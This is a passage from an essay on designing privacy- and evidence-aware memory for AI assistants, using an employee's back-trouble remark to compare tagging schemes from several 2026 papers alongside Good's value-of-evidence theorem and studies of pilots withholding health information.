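### A tag for the chair

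A full tag for the employee's remark might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The employee has back trouble |
| Source | Her own statement to the assistant, 3 March |
| Checks made | None |
| Standard | Her word is enough, because an unneeded chair and a wrongly refused one are about equally bad |
| Purpose | Choosing an office chair |
| Permitted uses | Furniture and other changes to her workstation |
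| Expiry | 3 March next year, or when she leaves the company |

Before each new decision, the software would check that the entry has not expired and that its permitted uses include that decision. Someone would then have to judge whether the source and checks are good enough for that decision. A request for a footrest in April would pass easily.

The warehouse ranking is not among the record's permitted uses, so the software keeps the record out of the model's input. This is safer than letting the model read the record and telling the model to ignore it. The software would exclude the record even if a surgeon's letter were listed under "checks made".

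Disability insurance isn't on the list of uses either, because nobody thought of it in March. But the employee filed the claim herself, so the benefits office can ask her to add it. Once she agrees, the office can see that the record contains only her unchecked word and that the company accepted this standard of evidence for buying furniture. The assistant should report that she mentioned back trouble in March and ask for a medical assessment.

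### Weak support, copies and corrections

With a tag like this, the benefits officer can see how weak the record is. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. Each stored claim is labelled with its role, such as an observed event, someone's report or a hypothesis, along with the dates for which it holds and the people, purposes and tasks it may serve. A user's message can count as a report but never as an observation, and a model's guess cannot become either, however often the agent summarises it. Two records count as independent only if they share no original source, so an insurer could not treat a copied remark as two pieces of evidence.

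In 19 of the 24 test cases that He and Yu wrote, the software could have released an unsafe statement. It released none of these statements without a qualification, while a simpler system that used only source labels released 18. The cases check that the software follows its own rules but do not test a language model.

Tags can also preserve permissions when an assistant copies or summarises a note. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, extends audience tags to summaries. If a summary mixes several notes that nobody can separate, only people entitled to see every note may see the summary. In tests on 10,000 invented histories, no forbidden item entered any of 200,000 model inputs, which follows from the design, whereas searching by relevance alone put forbidden items into 82% of inputs. Less predictably, Liu's software also found more of the facts that people were entitled to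 see. The share appearing in the top five results rose by 30 percentage points, because forbidden facts no longer took up places there.

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether records of this kind help an agent correct mistakes. Suppose an agent records that a software library passed a check. The library depends on a signing key, which somebody later revokes in a notice that mentions only the key. An agent with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because of something they depended on.

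Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, stores a list of what each verdict depends on. Before the agent reads a verdict, the software searches the whole memory for failures of anything on that list and marks the verdict as unsettled if it finds one. With this system, the agent published only 0.3% of the unsafe items and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Showing the agent the list instead was less safe, which suggests that software should act on some parts of a tag without relying on the model to interpret them. In the chair example, the same method could withdraw "best suited to desk work" if the employee's back recovered.

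### Good's theorem

A decision theorist might object that limiting evidence by purpose wastes information. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

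The proof is short. Let a₀ be the act someone would choose without looking at the evidence. If she looks and gets result e, she can still choose a₀, or switch to an act that now has a higher expected value. Averaging over all possible results gives

Σ P(e) × maxₐ E[u(a) | e] ≥ Σ P(e) × E[u(a₀) | e] = E[u(a₀)],

where u is the value of the outcome to her. The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of deciding without looking. They are equal only if a₀ remains a best choice whatever the result.

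For example, a bet that wins or loses 10 at even odds has an expected value of 0. Suppose a free test predicts the outcome with 80% accuracy. Half the time it predicts a win, and the bet is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The other half of the time it predicts a loss, so the bettor declines and gets 0. Taking the test is therefore worth 3 on average.

Good pointed out that consulting a stored record is also an observation, so the theorem applies to stored evidence too. The warehouse manager could cite the theorem to demand the chair record. But the source and the checks are also evidence, and reading them takes almost no effort, so the theorem supports including them in a tag. It is an argument only against restricting the permitted uses.

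The theorem assumes that the decision-maker updates correctly on what she learns and then chooses the best act. Language models that let irrelevant memories affect their answers violate this assumption. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result also does not extend to people with imprecise credences, such as "somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9", under the plausible decision theories for such cases. The theorem measures value only by the decision-maker's own goals, so a ranking that is better for the manager may be unfair to the employee.

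The theorem takes the supply of evidence as given, but in practice people may disclose less if they expect others to reuse what they say. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,220 pilots, who can lose their medical certificate if they have an anxiety or depressive disorder. Of these, 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, and 54.0% said they would report symptoms if a procedure protected their careers. Among those who withheld symptoms, 24.1% had scores that indicated a definite anxiety disorder, compared with 6.2% of those who did not. The examiners were therefore missing information about many of the pilots they most needed to identify.

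Some users of AI assistants are cautious for similar reasons. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled people. Three of them thought mainly about the company behind the assistant, and they told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted.

Suppose 100 employees with back trouble would ask for chairs if the company used their requests only to make decisions about furniture. Each chair is worth 300 dollars more to the company than it costs, and using the record of a request in a staffing decision is worth another 100 dollars. With the limit, the company gains 30,000 dollars. If it drops the limit and 30 people stop asking, it gains 70 × 400, or 28,000 dollars. If only 20 stop asking, it gains 80 × 400, or 32,000 dollars, which is more than it gains with the limit. So even if the company cares only about its own gain, whether it should keep the limit depends on how many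 people would stop asking without it.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse a related problem in which people distort information instead of withholding it. Borrowers, for example, open or close accounts to improve their credit scores, and they do this more when banks rely more heavily on the scores. In one illustration, a bank that keeps re-estimating how much weight to give the score settles on 0.7. It would make more accurate decisions if it committed to 0.6, although it would then be tempted to raise the weight to 0.75 because the data would be cleaner. Committing to a lower weight helps because a small reduction from 0.7 improves the data and loses very little accuracy.

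This model supports using such data less, but not ignoring them. A total ban on using the chair record in the ranking therefore needs another justification, such as the employee's right not to suffer for asking for help. But the model explains why a commitment matters. Once the company has the record, the manager will be tempted to use it, and the employee can't see whether he has. Software that withholds the record makes the company's promise easier to believe.

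### Is the standard redundant?

If the insurer knows that a claim is 85% likely and its own threshold is 90%, it doesn't need to know what threshold the chair office used. This applies Jeffrey's proposal for science to a company file. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI memory built along these lines. If an online service times out, the agent stores both "the service has failed" and "the service is temporarily overloaded", each with its own score, so it can try the service again later. On simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded about 59% of the time, compared with 54% for the best rival memory system.

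But Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. A language model supplies them, and each new claim starts between 0.7 and 0.9. When supporting evidence of strength s arrives, the software changes a score p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s), as if the new evidence were independent of the old. If the employee's remark started at 0.7 and the software counted a copy of it as new evidence of the same strength, the score would rise to 0.91 and pass the insurer's threshold.

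A record of the source could prevent this mistake. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that updating probabilities did no better than keeping the latest entry on a standard conversation test. It did much better on a test with contradictory and outdated information, once the system had an estimate of how reliable each observation was.

The objection is therefore a good reason to leave out the standard when the evidence or a trustworthy probability is available, but not to leave out the source or the checks. The standard is more useful when the company cannot keep the evidence. Suppose an officer reads a doctor's letter and returns it to protect the employee's privacy. From an entry such as "letter seen, sufficient for furniture", a later reader could tell that the officer may not have asked whether the employee could work.

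### When is it still the same task?

The manager might argue that both the chair and the ranking are ways of "looking after staff health". A tag with that purpose would permit both. Even honest users can disagree about how far a purpose extends.

Tonni and Shahid (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, studied this with an invented user who buys a desk for a temporary workspace. Twenty classmates and friends of the research team chose a rule for when an assistant could use the purchase in later recommendations: never, only for the same task, or for any task. After seeing one example of a use their rule allowed and one it blocked, they predicted whether the rule would let the assistant use the purchase when recommending a lamp for the same workspace and a bookcase for a new apartment. Ten of them got at least one prediction wrong or were unsure. Those who were wrong sometimes expected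 more privacy than their rule gave and sometimes less. The evidence is limited because the sample is small and half the participants finished in 41 seconds or less.

The examples they saw were of little help because every available rule would have blocked the second use. For one typical rule, Tonni and Shahid found this problem in 36 of the 39 possible pairs of examples. An example is more useful when some rules allow the second use and others block it. Three or four well-chosen examples were enough to identify any rule in the basic version of the system. For the chair record, the company could ask the employee whether it may use her remark to assign parking spaces near the entrance, since it would learn almost nothing by asking whether it may publish the remark.

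Tags should therefore list concrete decisions, and any other use should be forbidden until someone asks about it. This will block some legitimate requests. Tonni and Shahid's prototype, which relied on task names that users had confirmed, blocked all 12 test requests that continued a task under a new name. A language model recognised 11 of 12 such requests without wrongly accepting any others, though an AI system had drafted the labels used to score it.

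*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) instead sorts memories into five permitted uses and a category for memories the assistant may not use. A short fixed list leaves less room for creative descriptions of a purpose, but it can't distinguish as many purposes. Asking for the reasoning also helps, and some courts do this with evidence of past crimes. A manager who had to write "ranked lower because of what she said when she asked for a chair" would find it harder to present the ranking as concern for her health.

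### Effort and false reassurance

Few people will want to fill in seven fields for every note. Four of the eight participants who discussed the idea with Taheri and colleagues did not want to set privacy controls for every message. So the software would have to fill in most of each tag when it saves the note, while the source is still available.

Wang and colleagues' software recorded 99.8% of the true dependencies when they were mentioned in conversation together with the verdict. When the two came up in separate sessions, the agent published 9.4% to 22.1% of the unsafe items. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026), which proposes another kind of detailed record, also acknowledges that writing it takes extra computation.

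Suppose a tag costs 10 cents in computing and attention, and one untagged note in 1,000 leads to a 500-dollar mistake. The average loss is then 50 cents per note, so tagging is worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of these mistakes. Tagging a note about someone's favourite font is probably not worth even 10 cents. Companies could reserve full tags for facts about health, money or legal matters, and for other facts that might affect an important decision.

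A wrong tag can do more harm than no tag. If the software records "doctor's letter checked" but the letter was about another employee, the insurer may pay without looking further. A link to the letter would let the insurer check, if the company has kept it and the insurer is allowed to read it. Software should also treat a missing entry under "checks made" as unknown.

### When a restricted fact reveals a danger

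Now suppose the manager assigns the employee to lift heavy boxes. A strict purpose limit would stop the assistant from using the chair record even if the employee was likely to hurt herself.

Secrecy about health can have far worse consequences. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot with severe depression deliberately crashed an airliner, killing everyone on board. Percheron and colleagues note that he had not told the airline about his illness. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that pilots' unreported health problems contributed to at least 5% of fatal accidents in American general aviation in 2015. Many countries have laws on when doctors must notify the authorities about an unfit pilot.

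An emergency exception could prevent some of these accidents, but a broad one might discourage people from disclosing the problem. It should therefore cover only serious harm likely to happen soon, and only when a less intrusive response would not work. The GDPR's narrow exception for health data lets an organisation use them to protect someone's vital interests when the person the data concern cannot consent.

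The employee can consent, so the assistant should first tell her privately, without revealing anything to the manager, that the posting involves heavy lifting and ask whether she wants to raise it with anyone. A private warning would not be enough for a pilot who intended to crash, so an exception for that case would have to let someone alert the airline.

If the software hides the record from the model that helps the manager, a separate program would have to look for dangers. It could read the restricted records but send messages only to the person concerned or, in an emergency, to a designated safety officer. False alarms are another reason to contact the person privately first. Suppose one record in 10,000 points to a serious danger, and the program wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. The company should log each use of the emergency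 exception and tell the person afterwards, so that she can challenge it.

### Four designs

The simplest alternative to tagging is to admit only claims that meet one high standard, as John recommends for public science. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent for AI memory. A language model rates each proposed note five times, from 0 to 1, on how strongly the available text supports it. The software saves the note if the average is at least 0.7.

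In one test on long conversations, the gate reduced the false share of what the system stored from 50% to 34%, but it also rejected 42% of the correct facts, often because the conversation only implied them. The gate checks only whether a note matches its source. The employee did say that she had back trouble, so the note would probably pass even if she had made it up. Zhang and Li warn that users may mistake such notes for verified facts.

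The table compares this approach with the other three on the two decisions about the employee and on several general criteria.

| | Full tags (He and Yu) | Evidence with probabilities (Liao and colleagues) | One shared standard (Zhang and Li) | Permission tags (Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse ranking | Withholds the record | Allows it | Allows it | Withholds it only if the manager was not in the audience |
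| Insurance claim | Shows that the record is only her report | Gives a score, which may be inaccurate | Shows only that the note passed | Shows nothing about its strength |
| Unforeseen decisions | Need new permission | Can use the record at once | Can use it if they need no higher standard | Can use it if everyone present is in the audience |
| Withdrawing errors | Can trace derived claims | Lowers the score when contrary evidence arrives | Has no method after saving | Excludes notes whose sources someone has withdrawn |
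| Work for each note | Most | Moderate | Little for people, several model calls | Little if the chat system identifies who is present |
| Tests so far | 24 handwritten cases | Conversation and household tasks | Conversations and documents with planted errors | 10,000 invented histories |

Nobody has tested all four on the same decisions, so the table mostly compares what they are built to do. The shared standard does worst on the two decisions about the employee because it doesn't enforce permissions or show how strong the evidence is. It could still be useful as a first filter to catch notes that misreport what someone said.

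Permission tags and evidence with probabilities each supply what the other lacks. Together they could do most of what a full tag does, if the evidence includes its source and the permissions cover purposes as well as people. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) shows how to combine such permissions, by letting an agent read a document only if its sensitivity, authorised readers, scope and the current purpose all satisfy the rules. Under a rule like this, a manager who approves chairs and ranks staff could see the employee's record when approving a chair but not when ranking staff.

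For most notes, an assistant should store the source, any checks and the permitted uses, and add a probability only if it has a reliable way to estimate one. If it keeps a conclusion but not the evidence, it should also record the standard, because a later reader otherwise couldn't tell how demanding the original decision was.
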